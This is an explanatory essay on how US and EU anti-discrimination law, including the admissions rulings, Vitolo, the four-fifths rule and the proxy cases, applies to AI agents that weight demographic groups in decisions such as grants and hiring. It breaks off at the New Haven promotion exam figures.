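# Anti-discrimination law and the weighting of demographic groups by AI agents

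## Group-sensitive weighting and the legal ideas it meets

Anti-discrimination law limits the grounds on which employers, lenders, landlords, schools and public bodies may treat people differently. Legislatures and courts made most of it with human decision makers in mind. In their essay *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) observe that algorithms now screen job applications before any person reads them, and that AI plays a part in many credit and admissions decisions.

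An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal with little human direction. An official who asks an agent to distribute a relief fund may leave it to read the applications, check the documents, score each household's need, rank the households and send out the letters. Any of these steps can be affected by a protected attribute, which is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law restricts different treatment. Group-sensitive weighting means letting a person's membership of a demographic group change their score, rank, threshold or share. The term applies whatever the motive for the change and whether it helps or harms the person, so it covers both a bonus that a city council adopts to repair an old injustice and a penalty that nobody intended.

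### Two hundred grants

Suppose the agent has 200 grants to give and 1,000 applicants, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. It ranks everyone by need score alone and funds the top 200. Group A receives 150 grants, a selection rate of 25%, and group B receives 50, a rate of 12.5%. The impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's selection rate, is 12.5 / 25 = 0.5 for group B.

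An official can narrow the gap by moving grants from A to B. Because the number of grants is fixed, A loses one grant for each one B gains.

| Grants moved to B | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 of 600 (25%) | 50 of 400 (12.5%) | 0.50 |
| 20 | 130 of 600 (21.7%) | 70 of 400 (17.5%) | 0.81 |
| 30 | 120 of 600 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | 1.00 |

Moving twenty places from A to B is the smallest shift that lifts the ratio to 0.8 (nineteen gives 0.79), and moving thirty makes the rates equal. If the agent keeps to the need ranking within each group, the twenty people who lose places are the lowest-scoring winners in A, and the twenty who gain them are the highest-scoring members of B who had missed out. Because a single cut-off originally decided who won, each person who loses a place has a higher need score than each person who gains one. The result doesn't change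 for the other 960 applicants.

The ratio of 0.5 does not show whether the original split was fair, because an accurate score and a poor one can both produce it. Group A may contain more households in severe need, in which case an accurate score will produce a gap. But if the score counts unpaid bills that applicants can document, and members of B more often owe money to relatives, it will understate need in B.

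### Where a group can enter the decision

The simplest way to weight groups is to include a field for group on the form and have the model use it as it uses income or household size. The agent can also add points to the scores of one group or set a separate threshold for each group, and these two methods have the same effect. If members of group B get a bonus of *b* points and everyone faces the cut-off *t*, a member of B with raw score *s* succeeds when *s* + *b* ≥ *t*. This is the same as giving B no bonus and a lower threshold of *t* − *b*.

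This equivalence matters because computer scientists have proposed many such adjustments as technical corrections for bias. One sets different credit-score cut-offs for two groups so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group. Another rescales test scores within each group to remove the difference between the groups. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, argue that US courts would probably regard most of these methods as algorithmic affirmative action, which carries legal risk.

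A developer can also use the attribute only during training, for example by giving some past cases more weight or by penalising the model for gaps between groups. The finished model then scores applicants without any information about their group. Ho and Xiang grant that this approach has more legal appeal, but they doubt that it works well. In their example, a technology company predicts job performance from the number of elective computer-science courses a candidate took. Minority students took fewer of them, partly because they felt alienated in the classes, and for those students the number of courses barely predicts later performance. A model without access to the attribute weights the courses heavily and rejects strong minority candidates. Giving the model the attribute lets it learn that the courses predict performance differently in the two groups, which makes it more accurate and,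 on many definitions, fairer.

A developer can also take group membership into account when choosing between models. The developer trains several that predict about equally well, compares their results by group, and adopts the one with the smallest gap. The chosen model applies the same rule to everyone and does not use group membership to score any applicant.

Agents built on language models add two more routes. First, whoever sets up the agent may write a prompt telling it to give priority to women or to members of group B. Second, the model may have learned from its training text to rate people differently by name, dialect or neighbourhood, without any instruction to do so. No form field or line of code corresponds to this tendency, so a developer will usually find it only by comparing decisions.

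A model without access to a protected attribute can still use information about it. Banks and colleagues describe a lender whose model has no access to race but learns that people who shop at certain retailers, use certain banks or live in certain census tracts default more often. Each of these variables is a proxy, meaning that it is not a protected attribute but carries information about one. They predict default partly because residential segregation and unequal inherited wealth have tied them to race. Banks and colleagues therefore distinguish three things that people tend to confuse: a system producing unequal outcomes, a system doing so through proxies, and a person seeing those outcomes and acting to reduce them. In their view, a person takes race into account only in the third case, which they think carries the greatest legal risk.

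### Treatment and impact, direct and indirect

Disparate treatment is the US term for treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. Moving twenty grants to B because the recipients belong to B is a clear instance. Statistical accuracy is no defence. Ho and Xiang discuss a pension plan that charged women more because women in the relevant population lived about five years longer. The Supreme Court rejected the plan even though the generalisation was true. The same objection applies to an agent that correctly learns that members of one group default more often and lowers each member's score for belonging to it.

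Disparate impact is the US term for a neutral practice that harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court interpreted employment law to prohibit it in 1971, in a case about standardised tests and a high-school diploma requirement that shut out Black workers. After a 1989 decision weakened the doctrine, Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. The plaintiff must first show that a particular selection procedure causes the disparity. The employer must then prove that the procedure is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that serves the same purpose and that the employer refuses to adopt.

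European Union law draws a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination, but these terms do not correspond exactly to the US ones. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) defines direct discrimination as treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of a protected characteristic. Unlike disparate treatment, it requires no intent. This difference matters when a model treats groups differently without being prompted to. A European claimant can rely on the less favourable treatment itself, while US lawyers have to look for a discriminatory purpose in a developer or employer who may be unable to explain the system's output. Banks and colleagues think the US intent standard becomes unworkable in such cases.

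EU law and US constitutional law also treat proxies differently. In the EU, using a criterion "inseparably linked" to a protected ground, as pregnancy is to sex, counts as direct discrimination. US constitutional doctrine is more formal. Even a criterion that correlates closely with race is not a racial classification unless someone adopted it because of race.

Indirect discrimination arises when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a police force that required recruits to be at least 1.70 metres tall, which excluded a large majority of women. The organisation can defend such a rule by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Direct discrimination has no such general defence, only a limited set of exceptions in the legislation. Whether a court classifies a system as direct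 or indirect discrimination therefore largely determines who bears the burden of the inequality.

The protected attributes also vary by sector. In employment, EU law covers racial or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. In access to goods and services, the directives cover only racial or ethnic origin and sex. None of the directives covers income, although member states may go further than the EU minimum.

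### The four-fifths rule

The figure of 0.8 comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, as published in the regulations of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), agencies will generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for a substantially lower rate of selection. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group in employment, but not age or disability. In May 2023, the EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) explained how existing law on adverse impact might apply to AI selection tools.

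Four-fifths is a rule of thumb, and the guidelines qualify it in both directions. A gap larger than the rule allows may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, and a smaller gap may count if it is significant in statistical and practical terms. In the grant example, with 1,000 applicants, the gap between 25% and 12.5% is about 4.8 standard errors, far more than chance would normally produce. If every number were a tenth as large, A would get 15 grants for 60 applicants and B would get 5 for 40. The ratio would still be 0.5, but the gap would be about 1.5 standard errors, short of the two or so that statisticians usually require. With the split of 130 and 70 and every number multiplied by ten, the ratio of 0.81 would pass the four-fifths test, but the gap would be about five standard errors.

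If the ratio of selection rates falls below 0.8, the employer should show under the guidelines that the procedure is valid, meaning that it predicts or measures job performance. The employer does not have to shift places to the group with the lower rate. Where two procedures are substantially equally valid, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact. This supports choosing between models far more readily than it supports setting separate thresholds for different groups. If an employer keeps no figures and a group is under-represented in the job, agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data.

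The ratio is also just one of several measures of fairness. An auditor could compare how often the system wrongly rejects members of each group, or check whether people with the same score are equally likely to have the predicted outcome in each group. When the outcome is more common in one group than another, a model that satisfies one of these measures typically fails another, and disparate-impact doctrine offers little guidance on which to prefer.

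The guidelines may not last. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) described a plan to rescind their interpretive parts, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the rescission had gone to the White House for review, and no final rule appears to have followed by early December. Rescission would remove the agency's method for proving that a test is valid, but the plaintiff's claim and the employer's defence would survive because they are in the 1991 statute.

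### Which law binds whom

The US law that applies to an AI decision depends on the organisation and what it is deciding, as no single statute governs all such decisions. The Constitution's Equal Protection Clause binds government. When a public body classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the body to show that the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The Supreme Court applied this test in 2023 when it ended race-conscious university admissions. Classifications by sex get an intermediate test, and most others need only a rational basis. Private organisations are bound mainly by statutes, though Ho and Xiang note that courts interpret the employment and credit statutes largely in line with equal-protection doctrine.

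| Who uses the agent | Main federal law | Explicit weight on race | Unequal outcome from a neutral rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | Equal Protection Clause | Strict scrutiny | No constitutional violation without discriminatory purpose |
| Recipient of federal funds | Title VI, Civil Rights Act of 1964 | Same standard as the Constitution | No private lawsuits since 2001; the Justice Department dropped its own rule in December 2025 |
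| Employer | Title VII of the same Act | Disparate treatment | Disparate impact, in the statute since 1991 |
| Lender | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Disparate treatment | In dispute; a June 2026 Justice Department opinion denies any such liability |
| Landlord | Fair Housing Act of 1968 | Disparate treatment | Disparate impact, which the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 |

One organisation can fall in several rows at once. A state university is a public body, a recipient of federal funds, an employer and, in its dormitories, a landlord. Suppose it uses the same agent to rank scholarship applicants and candidates for office jobs, without any weight on race, and both rankings have an impact ratio of 0.5. A rejected job candidate can sue over the disparity and make the university prove that the ranking relates to the job. A rejected scholarship applicant cannot bring that claim under the Constitution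 or Title VI, and would have to show that the university meant to discriminate. If the university responds by adding points for race, it risks liability over both rankings. A lawyer therefore cannot tell a developer whether an agent "complies with discrimination law" without knowing who will use it and for what.

### Two readings of equality

The doctrines reflect a disagreement about what equality forbids. The anticlassification view, often called colour-blindness, holds that sorting people by group is wrong, whoever benefits. Chief Justice John Roberts took this view in 2007, when the Supreme Court struck down a Seattle plan that used race as a tiebreaker for places in oversubscribed schools. The plan failed even though it aimed at integration and could favour white or nonwhite pupils, depending on which way a school was out of balance. The argument for this view is partly that permitting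 benign classifications requires judges to tell them from harmful ones, and history gives little reason to trust judges to do so.

On the antisubordination reading, the wrong in discrimination is keeping a group in a lower position. A classification that entrenches a hierarchy therefore differs from one that helps dismantle it, even if both use the same demographic data. Banks and colleagues hold this view and object that colour-blindness treats the two as the same.

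The two views differ on the grants. Someone who holds the anticlassification view would object that twenty members of A lost their money to people with lower need scores, and would object just as strongly if the transfer ran from B to A. They would see no wrong in the original split of 150 and 50 unless someone designed the score to produce it. Someone who holds the antisubordination view would first ask who A and B are. If B is a group that the state long excluded from public aid, a ratio of 0.5 is itself a reason to act, and a transfer from B to A would be far worse than one from A to B.

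Disparate impact is awkward for the anticlassification side because it makes employers pay attention to group results. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in 2009 that it puts a "racial thumb on the scales". The Justice Department now maintains that the EEOC's guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) would limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Charlotte Burrows, a former EEOC chair, takes the opposing view in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She sees the doctrine as a check on whether a screening device measures what the job requires, which protects workers of every background.

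EU law contains elements of both readings. Its ban on direct discrimination expresses formal equality, the idea that like cases deserve like treatment, and its ban on indirect discrimination expresses substantive equality, which takes account of people's different starting positions. The US Supreme Court has been moving towards anticlassification. In April 2026 it narrowed the use of race in drawing electoral districts under the Voting Rights Act, and five weeks later a majority referred approvingly to "our colorblind Constitution" for the first time. Neither decision dealt with disparate impact in jobs or housing, but Banks and colleagues fear the reasoning will spread.

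The two readings differ most when a developer picks the model with the smaller gap. No applicant's score depends on group, but the developer considered group results when choosing the scoring rule. Banks and colleagues think a court could find that discriminatory, while the law professor Pauline Kim, whose work they cite, argues that such race-aware correction involves no racial classification and should not trigger strict scrutiny. A Supreme Court case about schools may supply part of the answer. In *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, Balingit (2026) reported in October that the justices will consider a race-neutral admissions policy in Maryland. A group of parents says the district designed the policy to admit more Black and Latino pupils at the expense of Asian American ones. The justices will decide whether the parents must show that the policy disproportionately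 harmed Asian American pupils in order to prove intentional discrimination.

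## Race as a factor in university admissions and public aid

Between 1978 and 2023, selective American universities could lawfully give some weight to an applicant's race, within limits. This period began with *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978), in which a white applicant sued after the medical school of the University of California at Davis rejected him. The school set aside 16 of the 100 places in its entering class for disadvantaged students and considered only minority applicants for them. Four justices of the Supreme Court found that the programme violated Title VI and four would have upheld it, so the outcome depended on Justice Lewis Powell, who wrote only for himself.

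*Race-Conscious Admissions and Equal Protection in Higher Education* (Anderson, 2024) recounts that Powell applied strict scrutiny and rejected most of the school's reasons. The school could not aim for a set percentage of any group or use race to make up for discrimination by society at large. But he accepted that a university has a compelling interest in a diverse student body, because students learn from a robust exchange of ideas. It could pursue that interest by counting race as one consideration among many, but not by using quotas.

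### Twenty points

In 2003 the Court struck down the University of Michigan's undergraduate admissions policy in *Gratz v. Bollinger* and upheld its law school's policy in *Grutter v. Bollinger*. The undergraduate college scored applicants on a 150-point scale and automatically gave 20 points to every member of an underrepresented minority. A perfect score on the standardised entrance test was worth 12 points, and a total of 100 guaranteed admission. The law school had no point system. Its staff read each file as a whole and treated race as one possible advantage, hoping to enrol enough minority students that they would not feel isolated.

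A fixed bonus is the easiest kind of group-sensitive weighting to write into software, and the Court rejected it while still accepting diversity as a reason for considering race. Justice David Souter objected in dissent that the ruling rewarded universities for hiding what they did. The undergraduate college's bonus showed how much weight race carried, whereas the law school left that weight to the judgement of its application readers.

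*Grutter* also required a university to consider race-neutral alternatives in good faith, avoid undue harm to other applicants and eventually stop considering race. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor expected that racial preferences would no longer be necessary 25 years later. When the Court upheld a University of Texas policy in 2016, it added that a university must state its goals precisely enough for judges to measure them.

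### Harvard and North Carolina

Students for Fair Admissions, a group founded by the legal strategist Edward Blum to oppose racial classifications, sued Harvard and the University of North Carolina in 2014. Both universities used race as a plus factor in holistic review, much as *Grutter* allowed. On 29 June 2023 the Court ruled against both in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, and Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for six justices.

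Harvard and North Carolina wanted to train future leaders and foster understanding between races. Roberts thought these aims worthy but too vague for a court to tell when a university had achieved them. He contrasted them with preventing a race riot in a prison, where a court can assess the danger. He also argued that the universities' racial categories did not fit their own idea of diversity, because the categories grouped South Asians with East Asians and had no clear place for applicants from the Middle East.

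He also found that the programmes harmed other applicants because of their race. He reasoned that admissions are zero-sum, so favouring some applicants disadvantages the rest. The court of appeals had found that Harvard's use of race reduced the number of Asian Americans it admitted by 11.1%. Among applicants in the second-highest tenth by academic record, the University of North Carolina admitted 83% of Black applicants, 58% of white applicants and 47% of Asian applicants.

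Roberts also argued that the programs relied on stereotypes, because a university that values an applicant's race for the viewpoint it brings assumes that people of one race think alike. Neither university could say when it would stop considering race. Black students made up between 10.0% and 11.7% of those Harvard admitted to the classes of 2009 to 2018, and he took that narrow range as a sign that Harvard was balancing the racial makeup of its classes by number.

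These objections leave developers of AI systems few options. A developer could easily meet the demand for a measurable goal by specifying that group B should receive 35% of the places, but the majority treated such a numerical commitment as racial balancing, which the Court's precedents already forbade.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Equal Protection Clause had never required colour-blindness. She argued that the same Congress that proposed the Fourteenth Amendment had also passed laws to help Black Americans. In her view, the majority had designed its demand for measurable goals so that every race-conscious plan would fail. She also argued that ignoring race burdens students for whom race is central to their identity, while other applicants remain free to present every part of themselves.

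Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting in the North Carolina case, imagined two applicants whose families had lived in the state for seven generations. John is white and would be the seventh generation of his family to attend the university. James is Black and would be the first, because the university excluded his ancestors. Jackson did not consider it neutral to let the university weigh John's family history but not the racial part of James's. *Racial Stereotypes About Asian Americans and the Challenge to Race-Conscious Admissions* attributes the split on the Court partly to two different understandings of the social science in the case.

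### What the ruling left open

The majority did not expressly overrule *Grutter*, and some scholars consider that omission significant. Park (2026), in *Is Race-Conscious Admissions Really Dead?*, reports the argument that the opinion is more race-conscious than many people realise. Feingold, in *Affirmative Action After SFFA*, concludes that the opinion's statement that race may never operate as a "negative" must be less absolute than it sounds. If it barred every policy that lowers any group's share of places, no racial classification could survive, yet Roberts said that a university may still use one to remedy its own past discrimination.

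The argument is sound as a reading of the text, but few university lawyers would want to rely on it. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that *Grutter* is overruled "for all intents and purposes". Anderson doubts that even the programme upheld in *Grutter* would pass today, and Feingold concedes that perhaps no facts would persuade the present Court. Most universities have acted as if the question were settled. Park reports that Black students made up 5% of Princeton's first-year class in 2025, their lowest share since 1968.

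Roberts allowed universities to consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives, "be it through discrimination, inspiration, or otherwise". The university must credit the individual's experience or a quality it shows, such as courage or determination, and may not use essays to rebuild the system the Court had struck down. Sotomayor dismissed the passage as an attempt to put "lipstick on a pig". Feingold takes it more seriously and imagines two students with identical records, one white and one Asian American, who both write about race. Giving either student a plus for racial identity would classify by race, but giving credit for what the student lived through and learned is a neutral criterion that a white student can also meet.

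The distinction between rewarding an applicant's courage and rewarding their race is harder to enforce when an AI agent reads the essays. A human reader can explain that an applicant's account of facing down harassment showed courage, but a language model that gives the same essay a high score may be responding to the courage or to the words that reveal the applicant's race. The university could test for this by changing the racial details in an essay, keeping the events and conduct the same, and checking whether the score changes.

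The majority in Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard (2023) did not decide whether military academies could consider race in admissions, because no academy was a party and the academies might have distinct interests. In December 2024, a federal judge in Maryland upheld the Naval Academy's use of race on national-security grounds. The Defense Department ended the practice at the service academies in 2025, before the Supreme Court had considered the question.

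### How the ruling reaches Harvard

Harvard is private, so the Equal Protection Clause does not bind it. It lost under Title VI, which holds recipients of federal money to the constitutional standard on race. No party in the Harvard case asked the justices to reconsider whether the statute and the Constitution set the same standard. But Justice Neil Gorsuch read Title VI as forbidding racial distinctions even where they would survive strict scrutiny.

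Anderson explains that courts interpret "program or activity" in Title VI broadly, so a violation in one department can endanger federal funding for the whole university. Title VI also covers recipients of federal funds outside education, so a private charity that distributes federal relief money through an AI agent must follow much the same rule on racial classifications as a city would.

### Relief money and scarce medicine

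The Harvard decision did not directly change the law on public aid, because the Court had never accepted diversity as a reason for racial preferences in that area. The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Strikes Down Affirmative Action at Harvard* (2023) notes that the Constitution already restricted such preferences more tightly in grants and contracts. A federal appeals court had already applied these tighter limits in *Vitolo v. Guzman* (2021).

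In March 2021 Congress created a $28.6 billion fund for restaurants that had lost income in the pandemic. For the first 21 days, the Small Business Administration was to process and pay only applications from businesses at least 51% owned by women, veterans or "socially and economically disadvantaged" people. The agency presumed that members of certain racial and ethnic groups were socially disadvantaged. Antonio Vitolo, who is white, owned a restaurant in Tennessee equally with his Hispanic wife. Her 50% share was below the threshold, so their application had to wait, and the money was likely to run out before the agency reached it. When a fund is too small for all its applicants, the order of payment decides who gets anything, even if the priority rule adds no points to anyone's score.

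The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Tennessee, Kentucky, Ohio and Michigan, ruled for Vitolo by two votes to one. The majority held that a government relying on past discrimination must identify specific episodes of intentional discrimination in which government took part. General evidence that minority businesses had suffered more was not enough. The majority also found that the racial presumption fitted its purpose badly, since it covered owners with roots in Pakistan but not Afghanistan, and in Japan but not Iraq. It saw an obvious neutral alternative, which was to give priority to any owner who had been unable to get credit or earlier pandemic relief. The majority rejected the preference for women under the more lenient test for sex classifications, but left the one for veterans in place. Judge Bernice Donald, in dissent, thought that Congress had ample evidence that earlier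 aid had failed to reach minority owners.

After this ruling and a similar one in Texas, the agency told nearly 3,000 priority applicants that it could not pay the grants it had already approved. Courts later cited the Harvard decision in similar rulings. In 2023 a federal court in Tennessee cited the decision's emphasis on an end date when it blocked certain preferences in federal contracting. In 2024 a court in Texas quoted the decision in holding that the Minority Business Development Agency could not limit its services to minority owners.

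When new Covid treatments were scarce in the winter of 2021–22, several state health departments ranked patients by their risk of severe illness and counted race as a risk factor.

| State | Weight given to non-white race or Hispanic ethnicity | For comparison | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | 2 points | Being 65 or older, or having diabetes: 2 points each | State removed the points in January 2022 |
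| Utah | 2 points | Congestive heart failure earned fewer | State removed the points in January 2022 |
| New York | One risk factor, with no points | A medical condition could also count as a risk factor | Courts dismissed a challenge because the plaintiffs lacked standing |

Under Minnesota's score, a healthy Black 18-year-old ranked above a healthy white 64-year-old. The states defended the weight given to race by citing higher Covid death rates among minority groups, and New York's guidance attributed the extra risk to longstanding health and social inequities. Minnesota and Utah withdrew their points after the conservative group America First Legal threatened to sue. In New York, federal courts dismissed two residents' suit without deciding whether the guidance was lawful, because neither man could show that it had injured him. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2023,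 when the shortage was over. Justice Samuel Alito added that if any government rationed treatment by race again, there would be a very strong case for the Court to review it promptly.

Therefore, no court has ruled on whether a state may count race as a medical risk factor, and the argument for doing so is stronger than the one that failed in *Vitolo*. Persad's *Antiracist Medicine in Colorblind Courts* notes that the Supreme Court and lower courts have described better health as a compelling interest, though only in passing. Narrow tailoring is harder to show, because a single weight for everyone who is not white combines groups whose risks differed, and courts usually reject such broad categories. A state could also have measured many causes of the higher risk directly, such as chronic illness, crowded housing or exposure at work. Persad expects policies that pursue racial equity without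 classifying patients by race to survive legal challenges much more easily.

### Neutral criteria chosen for their racial effect

An obvious response to these rulings is to replace race with a variable that tracks it. The school board in Fairfax County, Virginia, did something close to this in 2020 at Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology, a selective public school. It dropped the entrance test and the application fee, and reserved places for the strongest pupils at each middle school. Admissions staff did not know applicants' race. In the first year, the Asian American share of offers fell from 73% to 54%, while the Black share rose from about 1% to 8% and the Hispanic share from 3% to 11%.

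The Coalition for TJ, a group of parents and others, sued, alleging that the board had set out to balance the school racially. The Fourth Circuit ruled for the board in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023). It found no disparate impact on Asian American pupils, who made up about 49% of applicants and received 54% of the offers. It added that a wish to raise Black and Hispanic enrolment by race-neutral means was not constitutionally suspect. Judge Toby Heytens, concurring, wrote that courts had spent decades telling schools to try race-neutral methods first, and called it "quite the judicial bait-and-switch" to presume those methods unconstitutional. Judge Allison Rushing, dissenting, would have applied strict scrutiny to any policy motivated by racial balancing, even if its terms were neutral.

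The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in February 2024. Alito dissented, joined by Thomas, and attacked how the Fourth Circuit had measured harm. He imagined a school where 15% of pupils are Black and 10 of the 12 basketball players are Black. White parents pressure the coach, who removes five of the Black players on a neutral pretext. Black pupils still hold more than 15% of the team's places, so by the Fourth Circuit's measure they have suffered no harm. On that reasoning, he wrote, intentional discrimination is constitutional as long as it is not too severe.

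Scholars read this dissent differently. Banks and colleagues cite it as a sign that some justices would treat a neutral policy as discriminatory whenever its purpose is to change a school's racial composition. Hellman (2024), in *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means*, concludes that Alito's reasons did not concern which intentions the Constitution forbids. The basketball example supports her reading, because the coach plainly means to exclude Black players and the only question is whether their exclusion counts as harm.

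Courts have since divided on that question. The First Circuit sided with the Fourth in a case about Boston's selective schools, which had replaced their entrance exam for a year with grades and quotas by zip code. The Second Circuit disagreed in 2024, holding that Asian American families could challenge changes to New York City's specialised high schools without showing that their group had lost places overall. In 2025 the Third Circuit revived a suit against Philadelphia, whose admissions lottery favoured qualified pupils from certain zip codes, and held that a jury could find both a racial purpose and a racial effect. The Maryland case now before the Supreme Court raises the same question.

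The Trump administration has taken the strictest view of such substitutes. In February 2025 the Department of Education told schools that they could not drop standardised tests to increase racial diversity, but a federal judge in Maryland set the guidance aside in August on procedural grounds. In a July 2025 memorandum, the Attorney General warned recipients of federal funds against "unlawful proxies", meaning neutral criteria, such as geography or accounts of overcoming obstacles, chosen because they correlate with race. The memorandum cannot change the law, but it shows recipients which policies may draw an investigation.

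### Class rank and zip codes

Hellman uses two imagined state universities to explain why good lawyers disagree about these policies. One admits the top tenth of every high-school class, at least partly because this will bring in more minority students. The other marks down applicants from certain zip codes because this will bring in fewer. Neither uses race as a criterion, but both rely on the link between race and where people live.

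One line of cases implies that the class-rank plan is lawful. For decades the Court struck down explicit racial preferences where a neutral policy could have achieved the same diversity, which makes little sense if the neutral policy was also forbidden. But under a 1979 decision on hiring preferences for veterans, a neutral policy is unconstitutional if the government adopted it "because of" its adverse effect on a group, and not merely in spite of it. The Court also holds that good motives do not justify a racial classification. Together, these two rules seem to make the class-rank plan unconstitutional, along with the zip-code plan.

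Hellman considers three approaches a court could take. It could ignore intentions and allow both the class-rank plan and the zip-code plan, but a state could then exclude Black students through any neutral criterion. It could treat an intention to select by race like a racial classification and forbid both plans, but that would also threaten a city programme that funds birth attendants to reduce deaths among Black mothers. Hellman prefers to keep two prohibitions separate. Government may not treat individuals differently by race, and it may not act in order to harm a group. Under this approach, the class-rank plan is lawful because it does neither, but the zip-code plan is unlawful because its purpose is to exclude.

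This solution is most vulnerable to the majority's remark that admissions are zero-sum. If every place gained by one group is lost by another, a judge may doubt that anyone can intend the gain without intending the loss. Hellman has to answer that the university foresees the loss but does not seek it, the distinction the 1979 decision drew. Banks and colleagues fear that the reasoning of *Louisiana v. Callais*, the 2026 districting case, will lead the Court to the opposite conclusion.

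Remarks in the Harvard case give some support to policies that pursue racial diversity without classifying people by race. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that governments may still address the effects of past discrimination in ways that do not classify by race. Justice Neil Gorsuch observed that Harvard could nearly reproduce its racial mix by favouring poorer applicants and ending preferences for the children of donors, alumni and faculty. *Race-Neutrality, Baselines, and Ideological Jujitsu After Students for Fair Admissions* uses earlier statements by conservative justices to argue that such policies should count as race-neutral. However, none of the opinions the paper quotes directly addresses a policy that a university adopted because of its racial effect.

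Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, proposes a statistical test for whether a tool that uses proxies is narrowly tailored. The tool passes if it has the weakest total proxy power among the models that serve the goal equally well. If two models predict academic performance with the same accuracy and only one uses zip codes, the university should adopt the other. To check whether a variable is a proxy, an analyst can add the protected attribute to the model. If the variable then loses all its predictive power, it was only standing in for the attribute. Where a model with weaker proxies is slightly less accurate, Fagan suggests that lawmakers could set caps on proxy power as courts and developers learn more.

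The test works well when a model built for some other goal has picked up a proxy for race by accident. It cannot resolve the constitutional dispute, because Fagan assumes the goal is lawful. If the goal is diversity itself, the variable is useful because it tracks race, and minimising its proxy power would defeat that goal.

### A city with 200 grants

Suppose a city runs the relief agent described earlier, A and B are racial groups, and ranking by need alone gives A 150 grants and B 50. The city wants B to receive 70. If it tells the agent to add points for membership of B, it is using the kind of point system struck down in *Gratz*. If it tells the agent to pay members of B first until the money runs out, it is using the kind of priority rule blocked in *Vitolo*. Making the weight flexible would not save the plan, because the Supreme Court also rejected Harvard's flexible use of race.

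If the city's records show that it unlawfully denied relief to members of B, its best argument for using race openly would be that it is remedying that discrimination. It would need strong evidence, and it would have to explain why a race-neutral measure would not work and when the preference would end. Evidence that B is poorer because of discrimination across society would not be enough.

A neighbourhood bonus is the likely substitute. Suppose most applicants from the north side belong to B, and extra points for living there bring in 30 new winners, 24 from B and 6 from A. The 30 people who lose their grants live elsewhere. Of these, 26 belong to A and 4 to B, the group the rule was meant to help. Group A goes from 150 grants to 130, and B from 50 to 70. The city would reach the same totals by moving 20 grants directly, but that would change the result for 40 people instead of 60.

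Whether Group A has suffered a legally relevant harm depends on what its share of the grants is compared with. The group makes up 60% of the applicants and receives 65% of the grants, so it has not been harmed by the Fourth Circuit's measure. But it received 75% under the old rule, and Alito would count that drop as harm.

The agent would also leave unusually clear evidence of purpose. When a school board debates a policy for months, litigants have to argue about its purpose from scattered emails. If the city tells an agent to find any neutral rule that gives B at least 70 grants, the purpose is written in the prompt, and the agent may test thousands of variables to achieve it. On Hellman's account, the rule could still be lawful because the city wants to include B and does not want to harm A. If a court held the purpose impermissible, the city would have to prove that it would have adopted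 the same rule anyway, or face strict scrutiny.

That burden is easier to meet with a criterion the city can justify apart from its effect on either group. If the need score misses debts to relatives, which are more common in B, the city can have the agent count them for every applicant. Some members of A will gain as well, and B may end up with fewer than 70 grants. But the city can defend the change as a better measure of need, which would be a reason to make it even if B gained no grants.

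## Adjusting test results and selection models in US employment

Title VII makes employers liable for both disparate treatment and disparate impact, so an employer that finds a large racial gap in its test results may be sued whether it uses or discards them. Admissions offices and relief agencies mostly avoid this conflict. The U.S. Supreme Court considered a city facing it in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), and lawyers usually start with that case when a developer wants to correct a hiring model that selects too few members of a group.

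### The New Haven promotion exams

In late 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city had paid a specialist company $100,000 to write them. The company interviewed officers, rode with them on duty and sent out questionnaires to learn what the jobs required. It oversampled minority firefighters so that the exams would not favour white candidates by accident. The written part counted for 60% of the score and the oral part for 40%, as the city's contract with the firefighters' union required.

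| Exam | Group | Took it | Passed | Pass rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | White | 43 | 25 | 58.1% | 1.00 |
| Lieutenant | Black | 19 | 6 | 31.6% | 0.54 |
| Lieutenant | Hispanic | 15 | 3 | 20.0% | 0.34 |
| Captain | White | 25 | 16 | 64.0% | 1.00 |
| Captain | Black | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 0.59 |
| Captain | Hispanic | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 0.59 |

Passing did not guarantee a promotion, because the city charter required officials to fill each vacancy from the three highest scorers. With eight lieutenant posts open, only the top ten candidates were eligible, and all ten were white. Of the nine candidates eligible for the seven captain posts, seven were white and two were Hispanic, so no Black candidate could be promoted to any of the 15 posts.

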